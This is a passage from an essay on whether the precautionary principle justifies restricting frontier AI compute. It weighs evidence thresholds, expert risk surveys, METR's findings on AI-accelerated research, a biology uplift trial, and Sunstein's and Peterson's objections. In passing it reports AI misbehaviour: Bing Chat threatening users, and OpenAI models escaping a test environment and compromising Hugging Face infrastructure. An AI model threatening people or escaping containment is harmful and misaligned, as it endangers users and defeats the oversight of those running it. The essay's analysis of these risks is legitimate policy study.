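The obvious objection is that if the evidence required falls in proportion to the harm, a large enough imagined catastrophe would justify restrictions at any probability above zero. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, an estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the figure to 10 billion. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies, give trillions of expected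 deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Häggström thinks this is close to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and he does not rest his case on such calculations. The same reasoning could also be used to oppose restrictions, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe that only advanced AI would prevent.

Price's argument survives this objection if it is limited in two ways. First, a danger should have a credible causal account before anyone asks how probable it is, which excludes invented catastrophes. Second, the amount of evidence required should depend on the response. Price mostly discusses when to take a risk seriously, which may only mean funding research into it. A one-in-10-million chance of extinction is plainly worth a research budget. Whether it would justify closing the world's largest data centres is much less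 clear, because a false alarm would then be very expensive, and Douglas's reasoning requires more evidence when false alarms are expensive.

### What experts estimate

A sliding scale requires an estimate of the probability of harm to compare with the threshold. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Many others gave very low figures.

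The response rate was low, but even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, about 6 to 8% of those contacted would still put it at 10% or more. The median of 5% is 500,000 times Price's limit. It is even above the 2% chance of extinction from AI that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate, according to Häggström. Aaronson would accept that risk because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers.

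A more serious problem is that the survey's numbers may be meaningless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they are, because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Researchers also disagree by far more than measurement error could explain, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. The survey is good evidence that informed people find the danger credible, but weak evidence that its probability is 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%.

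### Whether rules or evidence should come first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for better evidence can prevent it from ever appearing. Companies hold most of the relevant information and have reasons to withhold it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers routinely advise firms not to write down dangers that an opposing attorney might later find. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a clean record can mislead, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after nine successful launches of its own.

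Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 examples, including registering frontier models, reporting compute use, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, a government AI institute was the only one of the 15 that the United States had in place in February 2025.

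They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation for years. The comparison is a useful warning about motives, but it does not show that the present calls are wrong. Warnings that came true are easier to remember than false alarms, so a list of famous delays is a biased sample. Tobacco also differs from AI catastrophe in that epidemiologists could already count deaths from smoking by the 1960s.

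On the opposing side, 17 researchers including Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that the risks used to justify "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. Such policies are expensive and hard to undo. The venture capitalist Martin Casado adds that what matters is marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing computer systems, and that discussion of it so far is mostly hypothetical. If nobody can test a probability estimate against past cases, a government that acts on it may never find out that the estimate was wrong. In the meantime, regulators can deal with particular uses of AI as problems appear, which AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends over general rules.

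The argument for waiting until harm has been shown is a good one for harms that start small. If a hiring program discriminates, somebody can complain, a court can award damages and the regulator can learn from the case. The argument is much weaker for a harm whose first clear instance might be a catastrophe.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though it didn't specify what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds mainly as a way to decide who has to register, so a company wrongly included has to do some extra paperwork. Their argument supports requiring buyers of frontier compute to report how they use it, but it doesn't justify a substantive rule such as a ban on all training above a threshold. Anyone who wants to deny those buyers chips also needs evidence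 of danger.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important new evidence in 2026 concerns the pace of AI development. Between August and October, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They measured progress using Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that gives each model a single capability score.

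*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
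| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Much of the data comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

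Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling is a larger effect than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments that use compute. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the algorithm speed-up, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easier discoveries running out, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

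Although this evidence doesn't measure harm, it supports the premise that proof may come too late, because faster improvement in capabilities leaves less time between a warning sign and a dangerous system. It also strengthens the causal account, where the step people often find hardest to believe is AI improving AI.

Outsiders can't check much of it, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company worried about a race, but a government deciding whether to restrict compute would have to act on a summary unless it had the legal power to see the redacted evidence. Casper's process rules would fill this kind of gap.

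### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to Cotra, one of its thresholds applies when the company observes *or expects* capabilities improving at twice their best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its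 overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that according to a document published the day before, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both judgements can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier document concerns a single model.

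The words "or expects" make this a working example of a precautionary trigger. By Anthropic's own account, a threshold that counted only observations would not have applied in November. The drawback is that an expectation depends on who holds it, and here that was the company that would bear the burden. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier attempt, Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

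Meeting the threshold also does not by itself show serious danger. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anyone who uses this trigger to justify a worldwide restriction therefore has to explain why an early warning, designed to go off while the risk is still low, should have such a large consequence.

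### A trial with 153 novices

The best direct test of a dangerous capability points the other way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

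Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial does not show that the models were harmless. So few people finished the tasks that it could easily have missed an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It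 also tested novices, who may not notice when a model gives them a wrong answer, so a trained biologist could get more help from the same model.

The trial's result is also quickly becoming outdated. If METR is right, Anthropic's models progressed about twice as fast in the year after October 2025 as they had before, and the trial ended before that year began. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

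Forecasters did badly on both questions. Before the trial, biologists and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how much the models would help, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt underestimated the pace of research, expecting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These errors are a reason to distrust any rule that depends on one precise estimate, whether alarming or reassuring.

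The evidence of 2026 fairly clearly meets the threshold of a credible causal account. It also meets the threshold of measured capability for speeding up AI research, but not for helping novices make biological weapons, where the best trial is inconclusive and out of date. A government would have to act on these studies if it required only a plausible mechanism and signs that the mechanism has begun to operate, but not yet if it required a measured ability to cause mass death.

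### One training run or the whole series

A government that has settled on a threshold must still decide what to apply it to. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem for precautionary principles in general in *Time for caution* (2022), and Kate Vredenburgh, also a philosopher, applies it to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*.

Suppose the government restricts any activity with at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each frontier training run adds a chance of 0.05%. Every run is well below the threshold, but the chance that at least one of *n* runs ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ, which passes 1% at the 21st run and reaches about 2.5% at the 50th. The 21st run is no more dangerous than the first, and if the earlier runs went well, the risk from them may be over, so the next decision again involves only 0.05%. To account for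 the total risk, the government has to include the runs still to come in each decision.

Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle does not determine whether to assess AI systems one at a time or as a series. Applied to one system, it may permit or even require development, since the added risk is tiny and the benefits are large. Applied to the whole series, it probably recommends caution. Risk thresholds are also usually vague, so even someone who knows that the total risk is close to the threshold can deny that one more system would exceed it. Vredenburgh concludes that how far ahead governments look will depend on politics and culture, and she is pessimistic because of governments' record on climate change.

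The problem is worse for harms that build up. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, and accumulative ones, which resemble a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without visible trouble by borrowing from one another when they are short, until a shock arrives that the system can no longer absorb. If AI systems weaken institutions in this way, each new one leaves the world slightly more fragile, and there may be no small accidents to serve as a warning.

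The same difficulty affects proposed levels of acceptable risk. Häggström warns that someone who accepts a 2% risk of extinction for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and for competitors' models too. After 35 such releases, extinction would be more likely than not. Price's figure has a milder version of the problem. One accident per 10 million flights is tolerable partly because the world survives each accident and airlines learn from it. If developers did 100 dangerous runs a year, each with a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction, the annual risk would be 1 in 100,000.

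### What a standing limit changes

A standing compute limit seems like a natural solution because it replaces many small decisions with one. Governments would ask how much risk all the training runs above the limit would add over the years, so a developer could no longer avoid restriction by showing that its own contribution was negligible. The states that control the chips are also well placed to consider that total risk, because they can limit training runs across all developers, whereas a company sees only its own runs and most governments see only those in their own country.

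Even with a limit, someone has to decide whether to add up the risk over five years or fifty, and a longer period makes almost any limit look too loose. Training runs below the limit also continue, and their risks add up. As algorithms improve, the limit may cover less of the danger each year.

Even with a standing limit, small increases can add up through amendments. Suppose developers ask to raise the limit by 26%, which adds very little risk. If governments agree to ten such requests, the limit becomes about ten times as high. Exceptions for promising medical projects can add up in the same way. A standing limit therefore solves the problem of repeated small choices only if it is hard to change, but governments also need to tighten it as algorithms improve. One solution is to make the limit much harder to loosen than to tighten.

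A compute limit can be justified even though a training run just above it is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. Speed limits have the same feature, and they work because there is good evidence that driving at 30 kilometres an hour in a town is safer than driving at 100. The exact figure is arbitrary only within a range that the evidence supports. The compute limits that MIRI and Aguirre propose differ by a factor of a thousand, and the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to prefer one to the other. METR measured how fast one company's models were improving, and Hong and colleagues measured what novices could do in a laboratory, but neither study links a level of training compute to a level of danger.

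## The objection that precaution forbids every option

The trials and estimates of 2026 concern the dangers of AI, but restricting compute is dangerous too. When a measure against one risk creates or increases another, the second is called a countervailing risk. Such risks are the basis of Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option.

### Sunstein's argument

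The argument that Sunstein gave in 2003 has three premises.

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that may cause serious harm, once the harm is scientifically plausible.
2. Leaving a risky activity alone may cause serious harm.
3. Regulating it may also cause serious harm.

*Conclusion:* the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

A more common complaint is that precaution costs too much, because a society that spent heavily on every speculative danger would soon be poor. Sunstein thinks this complaint is incomplete, because poverty is itself a danger and the principle would require precautions against it too.

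Regulation can do harm by withholding benefits. A government that requires long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them. Regulation can also push people toward a dangerous substitute, as when a country bans nuclear power and burns more coal. Finally, regulation costs money, which can shorten lives because poorer people tend to die younger. One estimate is that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, and another estimate is $15 million. Sunstein doesn't endorse either number. His argument requires only that reasonable people believe in the effect, because the strong principle applies even when the evidence is speculative.

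His arsenic case shows how these harms combine. In 2001 the American government considered lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. If every $7.25 million spent causes one death, the rule would also cause about 28 deaths a year. If it takes $15 million to cause one death, the rule would cause about 13. The net effect could therefore range from 99 lives saved to 23 lives lost each year.

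The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also said that in parts of the West and Midwest, where natural arsenic can exceed 700 parts per billion, the cost of removing it had forced some water companies to close. Their customers then dug wells and drank worse water than before. A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both the old limit, because arsenic may kill people, and the new one, because the expense and the wells may kill people.

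The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He points out that nobody could say how many households would switch to wells or how much sicker they would become. That is a fair criticism of the example as cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't help the strong principle, which tells governments to act on serious dangers that nobody can yet measure.

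### Five mental habits

Many people think the precautionary principle gives them guidance, which is odd if it forbids every option. Sunstein's explanation is that they notice only some of the risks. He names five habits of mind that determine which risks they notice, and each could affect how people think about AI.

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. In experiments, people who owned a coffee mug valued it far more than people who did not. When a new technology appears, people therefore pay much more attention to the harm it might add than to the benefits a ban would forgo. This probably inclines them to favour restricting AI, because an undiscovered cure is only a forgone gain. But a company that owns a large data centre would experience a compute cap as a loss.

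*Belief in a benign nature* makes people suspect that danger comes mainly from human intervention. Most people think natural chemicals are safer than man-made ones, but 85% of toxicologists in one survey disagreed. The belief applies only loosely to AI, where the nearest equivalent is treating a world without advanced AI as a safe baseline, although people in that world still die of diseases AI might help to cure. Some opponents of restriction make the reverse mistake of assuming that society can absorb whatever technology does to it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wanted to replace precaution with a principle of "resilience" on roughly these grounds. Sunstein rejects that principle too, because some systems are resilient but many are not.

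People who rely on the *availability heuristic* judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a vivid example of AI risk from July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A patient who dies because a chip shortage delayed a drug is much harder to picture. But the heuristic can also make people too calm. Residents of flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood, and people may similarly underestimate the risk from AI because there has never been an AI catastrophe.

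*Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

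Human extinction is more frightening to think about than an electric shock, so many people may react to a 5% chance of extinction much as they would to a 0.05% chance. The thought of a hostile government building advanced AI first could have a similar effect on people who oppose restrictions.

*System neglect* is the failure to see that changing one part of a system changes the others. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in a simulated region of the world. Many of them, including highly educated ones, caused disasters, for example by adding cattle until the herds overgrazed the land. People who propose cutting off a country's chips may likewise forget that the country will look for another supplier, while those who oppose any limit may overlook the pressure that each company's new model puts on its rivals to hurry.

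Loss aversion seems the most likely of the five habits to favour restriction on balance, but even that is uncertain, because a restriction brings immediate losses and uncertain future benefits, and people tend to put off decisions of that kind. The legal scholar David Dana, whom Sachs cites, defends precaution as a correction for this tendency. Explaining why people have a fear doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Sunstein, for example, thinks probability neglect influences public attitudes to global warming, but also that the facts seem to justify aggressive controls on it.

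### Applying the argument to compute

Restricting frontier compute could do serious harm in several ways.

- People may die waiting for treatments that AI would have helped to find.
- Safety researchers would have less compute for studying large models, and defenders against cyberattacks would have weaker tools.
- Countries that lose access may race to make their own chips, or developers may move to places with less oversight.
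- Supplier states could use their control of chips to dominate everyone else.
- A government that attacked or sabotaged a forbidden data centre could start a war.

The strong principle applies to these harms as long as they are serious and scientifically plausible, though any sensible decision would also depend heavily on their size. Each has a causal explanation at least as clear as the one for an AI catastrophe, and some have precedents.

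The strong principle therefore forbids supplier states from leaving compute unrestricted, because advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. It also forbids a worldwide ban, because of the harms just listed. It forbids a cap too, because training below the cap may still be dangerous and enforcing the cap brings many of the same dangers as enforcing a ban. It even forbids a rule that only requires developers to report large training runs, because the runs would go ahead.

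Reversing the burden of proof doesn't help either, because a worldwide restriction is also a large and risky undertaking, and the burden would fall on the governments that impose it. They could not show in advance that the restriction would cause no war and no deaths through delay, just as a developer could not show that a training run is safe.

### Replies that set aside the harms of regulating

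The first premise treats regulation as one of the risky activities that the principle covers. Some defenders deny this. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests reading the principle in a context where one danger is salient. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, for example, the precaution is against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. The philosopher Daniel Steel rejects this reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, his book-length defence of precaution. He sees no justification for disregarding a plausible and significant harm of one's own proposal. Ignoring such a harm would also confirm Sunstein's point about selective attention.

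Another reply relies on the common belief that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If so, the harm a technology does might count for more than the harm of going without it. But as Steel points out, regulating is something a government does, so the harm that regulation causes would count for more than the harm a government fails to prevent by not regulating. A supplier state that withholds chips is also acting, not merely declining to help, because the chips belong to a company that wants to sell them and the state stops the sale.

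Sachs offers a more practical reply, describing the strong principle as a presumption in favour of regulation, which the proponent of an activity can overcome with evidence. While the presumption holds, regulators can require warnings or restrict where the activity takes place instead of banning it. American drug regulators have used such a system for decades without being paralysed. Under it, a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the risks are acceptable.

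Sunstein uses the same drug regulators as an example of precaution that can lead to deaths. Both views can be right. The system gives clear guidance because the drug company has to prove its case, while the agency does not have to prove its case for refusing a drug. Legislators chose that arrangement, perhaps for good reasons, but the strong principle cannot have been the reason, since it applies equally to refusals.

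Sachs accepts that legislators should try to identify countervailing risks before they pass a law, but denies that they must give speculative risks the same weight as documented ones. In 2008 Congress banned several phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from children's toys because of evidence that they disrupt sexual development. Manufacturers might have switched to something worse, but Sachs thinks Congress was right not to wait to find out. This reasoning is convincing when the evidence for one risk is much stronger than the evidence for the other. It supports a compute restriction much less, because an AI catastrophe is also speculative, and opponents could use the same argument to give more weight to the well-documented costs of halting trade.

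### Raising the threshold

A more promising reply is to apply the principle only to harms above some level of severity or plausibility. If the harms of one option fall below that level, the principle does not forbid that option, and the contradiction disappears.

If the principle applies only to human extinction, delayed medicines, lost income and domination by supplier states no longer trigger it, however bad they are. War still triggers it if a nuclear war might kill everyone. So does the possibility that humanity will need advanced AI to survive some other danger, which was Aaronson's reason for tolerating a 2% risk of extinction. Someone who thinks both possibilities are too far-fetched to count can use the principle to argue for restriction without contradiction.

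If the threshold is instead ten million deaths, AI still triggers the principle, but so does a nuclear war that leaves billions of survivors, and perhaps a long delay in medical research. Demanding better evidence does not reliably answer the objection either. If a causal account is enough, both AI and war qualify. If the rule requires evidence from past cases, war between great powers qualifies and AI catastrophe does not, so the principle would oppose restriction.

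Steel points out that a threshold does not always remove the contradiction, because the harms of a precaution may also reach the threshold. It works only when they don't, so somebody has to check each proposal.

### Steel's consistency test

Steel builds this check into the principle. He calls each way of setting the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy a *version* of the principle. A precaution then has to be proportional, which means meeting two requirements:

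- *Consistency.* The version that justifies the precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency.* Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the less costly one is preferable.

Steel argues, for example, that climate change could be catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

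We can test compute restrictions against this version of the precautionary principle: *governments should significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could kill ten million people.* We assume that training frontier AI meets the condition.

The precautionary principle would permit a restriction under which supplier states sell frontier chips to any buyer, at home or abroad, that admits inspectors and holds each new model for several weeks of outside testing. A buyer that breaks the terms gets no more chips. Buyers can get what they need by complying, so they have less reason to build a rival supply chain. Refusing a sale is far from an act of war, and a delay of weeks is unlikely to cause anything like ten million deaths. An opponent could object that a pandemic might break out during those weeks that only the new model could stop, but that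 would take a coincidence, and an exemption for emergencies would deal with it.

Precaution cannot justify every restriction on AI compute. For example, supplier states might ban frontier training everywhere and threaten to bomb any data centre that breaks the ban, including those in countries with nuclear weapons. A strike could escalate into a nuclear war, which could easily kill ten million people. The version of the precautionary principle that recommends restricting AI therefore also recommends against enforcing the ban this way. Similarly, precaution cannot justify a preemptive war if every version of the principle that recommends the war also recommends against it. Steel mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a possible example.

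Governments can then use the efficiency requirement to choose between restrictions that pass. If a flat cap and a licence both restrict dangerous training enough, governments should choose whichever costs less. A reporting rule would be cheaper than either, but it does not significantly restrict anything, so this version does not support it.

One weakness of the test is that its result depends on where the threshold is set. If only extinction counts, the bombing policy passes for anyone who is confident that some people would survive a nuclear war. A rule that approves the policy for that reason is hard to take seriously. The reviewer of Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel leaves the word "catastrophe" largely undefined. It is easy to say that climate change is a catastrophe and a carbon tax is not, but that doesn't show how to classify harder cases.

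The test's other weakness is that it ignores how likely each harm is once both are plausible. Suppose leaving AI compute unrestricted carries a 5% chance of killing ten million people, while a ban removes that risk but adds a 0.1% chance of an equally deadly war. The ban would make a disaster of that size fifty times less likely, yet it fails the test because both dangers have a plausible mechanism. A better rule would compare how likely the two harms are.

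### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that comparing likelihoods doesn't save the principle. He proved that even a modest precautionary rule conflicts with other conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) explains and disputes this result in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

Peterson assumes that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and has a rough idea of how likely they are, but has no exact probabilities. Some outcomes are bad enough to count as "fatal". The most general form of the theorem has four conditions:

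- *Precaution.* If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other. Negligible likelihoods don't count.
- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- *Total order.* Preferences cover every pair of acts and never run in a circle.
- *The Archimedean condition.* If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

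Nobody can satisfy all four. The main conflict is between the first and the last, and an example adapted from Boyer-Kassem shows why. In the example, two policies have the following chances, and only the worst outcome counts as fatal.

| Outcome | Value | Unrestricted compute | Restricted compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great benefits | +10 | 25% | 15% |
| Modest benefits | +5 | 25% | 35% |
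| Serious accident | −5 | 25% | 35% |
| Catastrophe | −10 | 25% | 15% |

Restriction lowers the chance of great benefits and the chance of catastrophe by the same amount, and both policies have an expected value of zero. Under the Archimedean condition, there is always some exchange of this kind that leaves two policies equally good. Under the precaution condition, the policy with the lower chance of catastrophe is better. The two conditions therefore contradict each other. Peterson considers the other conditions reasonable, so he gives up precaution.

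Boyer-Kassem accepts that the theorem follows from its assumptions but disputes the assumptions. He first objects that it covers only cases where people can list the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most under ignorance, as when nobody expected refrigerants to damage the ozone layer. This objection limits the theorem, which may exclude much of what people fear from AI. But it doesn't help governments much, because without a list of outcomes they can't tell whether a restriction is safer than the alternative.

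Boyer-Kassem's strongest objection is to the Archimedean condition, which allows ordinary benefits to make up for a fatal outcome. Calling an outcome fatal is meant to rule that out. Anyone who believes in precaution has already rejected the condition, so it isn't surprising that precaution conflicts with it.

He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition counts only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, there are two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. One kills the repair team in a single scenario with an 8% chance, and the other kills them in four scenarios with a 5% chance each. The second method is worse, with a total risk of 20%, but applying Peterson's condition means comparing 8% with 5% and choosing it. The same mistake would matter for compute, because a restriction might fail through war, secret development or abuse of power, and a rule that counted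 only the most likely of these would understate the restriction's danger.

Peterson pointed out in his reply, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), that Boyer-Kassem does not question the theorem's logical validity. Boyer-Kassem answered in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that he stood by his objections. He seems right that the theorem does not refute precaution, since supporters have good reason to reject one of its premises. But he admits that he hasn't shown the principle to be coherent.

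Peterson himself would keep the precautionary principle as a rule about what to believe. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, under this rule people should prefer false alarms to missed dangers and consider the views of all experts. Governments that followed it might take warnings about AI more seriously, but they would still need another rule to decide whether to restrict compute.

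### The price of rejecting trade-offs

In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, the philosophers Bartha and DesRoches propose a rule that openly rejects the Archimedean condition. Under this rule, a decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie. Words in a dictionary are ordered similarly, by the second letter only when the first is the same.

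This rule avoids Sunstein's paralysis because one option will normally have the lowest total probability of catastrophe, whether from AI or from the restriction. It also favors the ban that failed Steel's test, since 0.1% is less than 5%. But it would favor the ban just as strongly if the ban lowered the probability only from 5% to 4.999%, however large the lost benefits, unless losing them was itself a catastrophe.

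Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, raises a further problem about the line between catastrophes and other harms. Suppose a government deciding on a lockdown during an epidemic counts a certain number of intensive-care patients as a catastrophe. Its experts agree that if the country stays open, the highest possible number is one below that line, and the economic gain seems worth it. Then the least reliable expert arrives and predicts one more patient, which would reach the line. Because there is now some chance of catastrophe, no economic gain, however large, can justify staying open. A vague line would avoid this jump, but then the rule either allows circular choices or leaves no permissible option.

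Stefánsson allows that extinction may be an exception, because almost dying out may be different in kind from dying out. The rule is therefore most plausible for extinction, the danger that most worries many advocates of compute limits. It is much less plausible if they define a catastrophe as ten million deaths, because one more death would then outweigh any benefit.

### What survives the objection

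Sunstein's argument defeats the unrestricted strong principle. A rule that forbids anything that may cause serious harm cannot justify restricting compute, because it forbids the restriction too. None of the replies saves that rule, and the successful ones replace it with a narrower rule that has a higher threshold, a consistency test or a comparison of likelihoods.

The objection does not affect the weak principle, because governments can apply that principle to several dangers at once without contradiction. They should not dismiss the risk from AI, or the risk that a chip embargo leads to war, just because nobody has proved it.

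Any version of the principle between these two has to count both the risks of restricting compute and the risks of not restricting it. Suppose a restriction lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 3%. If it also adds a 1% chance of an equally bad war, the total risk falls to about 4%, so the restriction still makes the world safer. If it adds a 3% chance of war, the total rises to about 6%. An advocate who mentions only the lower chance of an AI catastrophe has not yet made a precautionary case.

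The count should also include side benefits. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, whom Sachs cites, found that analysts of regulation tended to look for its unintended harms and overlook its unintended benefits. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions, for example, also reduces other pollution. A limit on frontier compute might similarly slow the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks, even if that was not its purpose.

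Governments can't put reliable numbers on most of this, and requiring them to would create another kind of paralysis. American law required the EPA to weigh the costs and benefits of a range of alternatives before it restricted a chemical. When Sachs wrote in 2011, the agency had still not managed to take asbestos off the market. Steel therefore adds that governments should avoid any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty prevent them from acting. Supplier states could act on rough estimates, as long as they require the same quality of evidence for the dangers of restricting compute as for the dangers of AI.

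## Reasoning from the worst case

If a government cannot estimate, even roughly, how likely each disaster is, it needs a way to choose without probabilities. The best-known candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it requires only listing the possible outcomes and ranking them.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the maximin rule with a choice between two gambles. You either win $100 or get shot in the first, and either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist in the second. If nobody can tell you the odds, you would choose the second gamble under maximin, and most people would agree with that choice.

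Maximin looks foolish in other cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6 with one worth 15 or 5. Under maximin you choose the first because its worst outcome is better, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. You would do so even if you knew the second option had a 99% chance of yielding 15. Maximin therefore needs some limit on when it applies.

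### Gardiner's conditions

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner proposes such a limit. He takes three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice:

- *No reliable probabilities.* The decision-maker cannot say how likely the outcomes are, or can do so only very insecurely.
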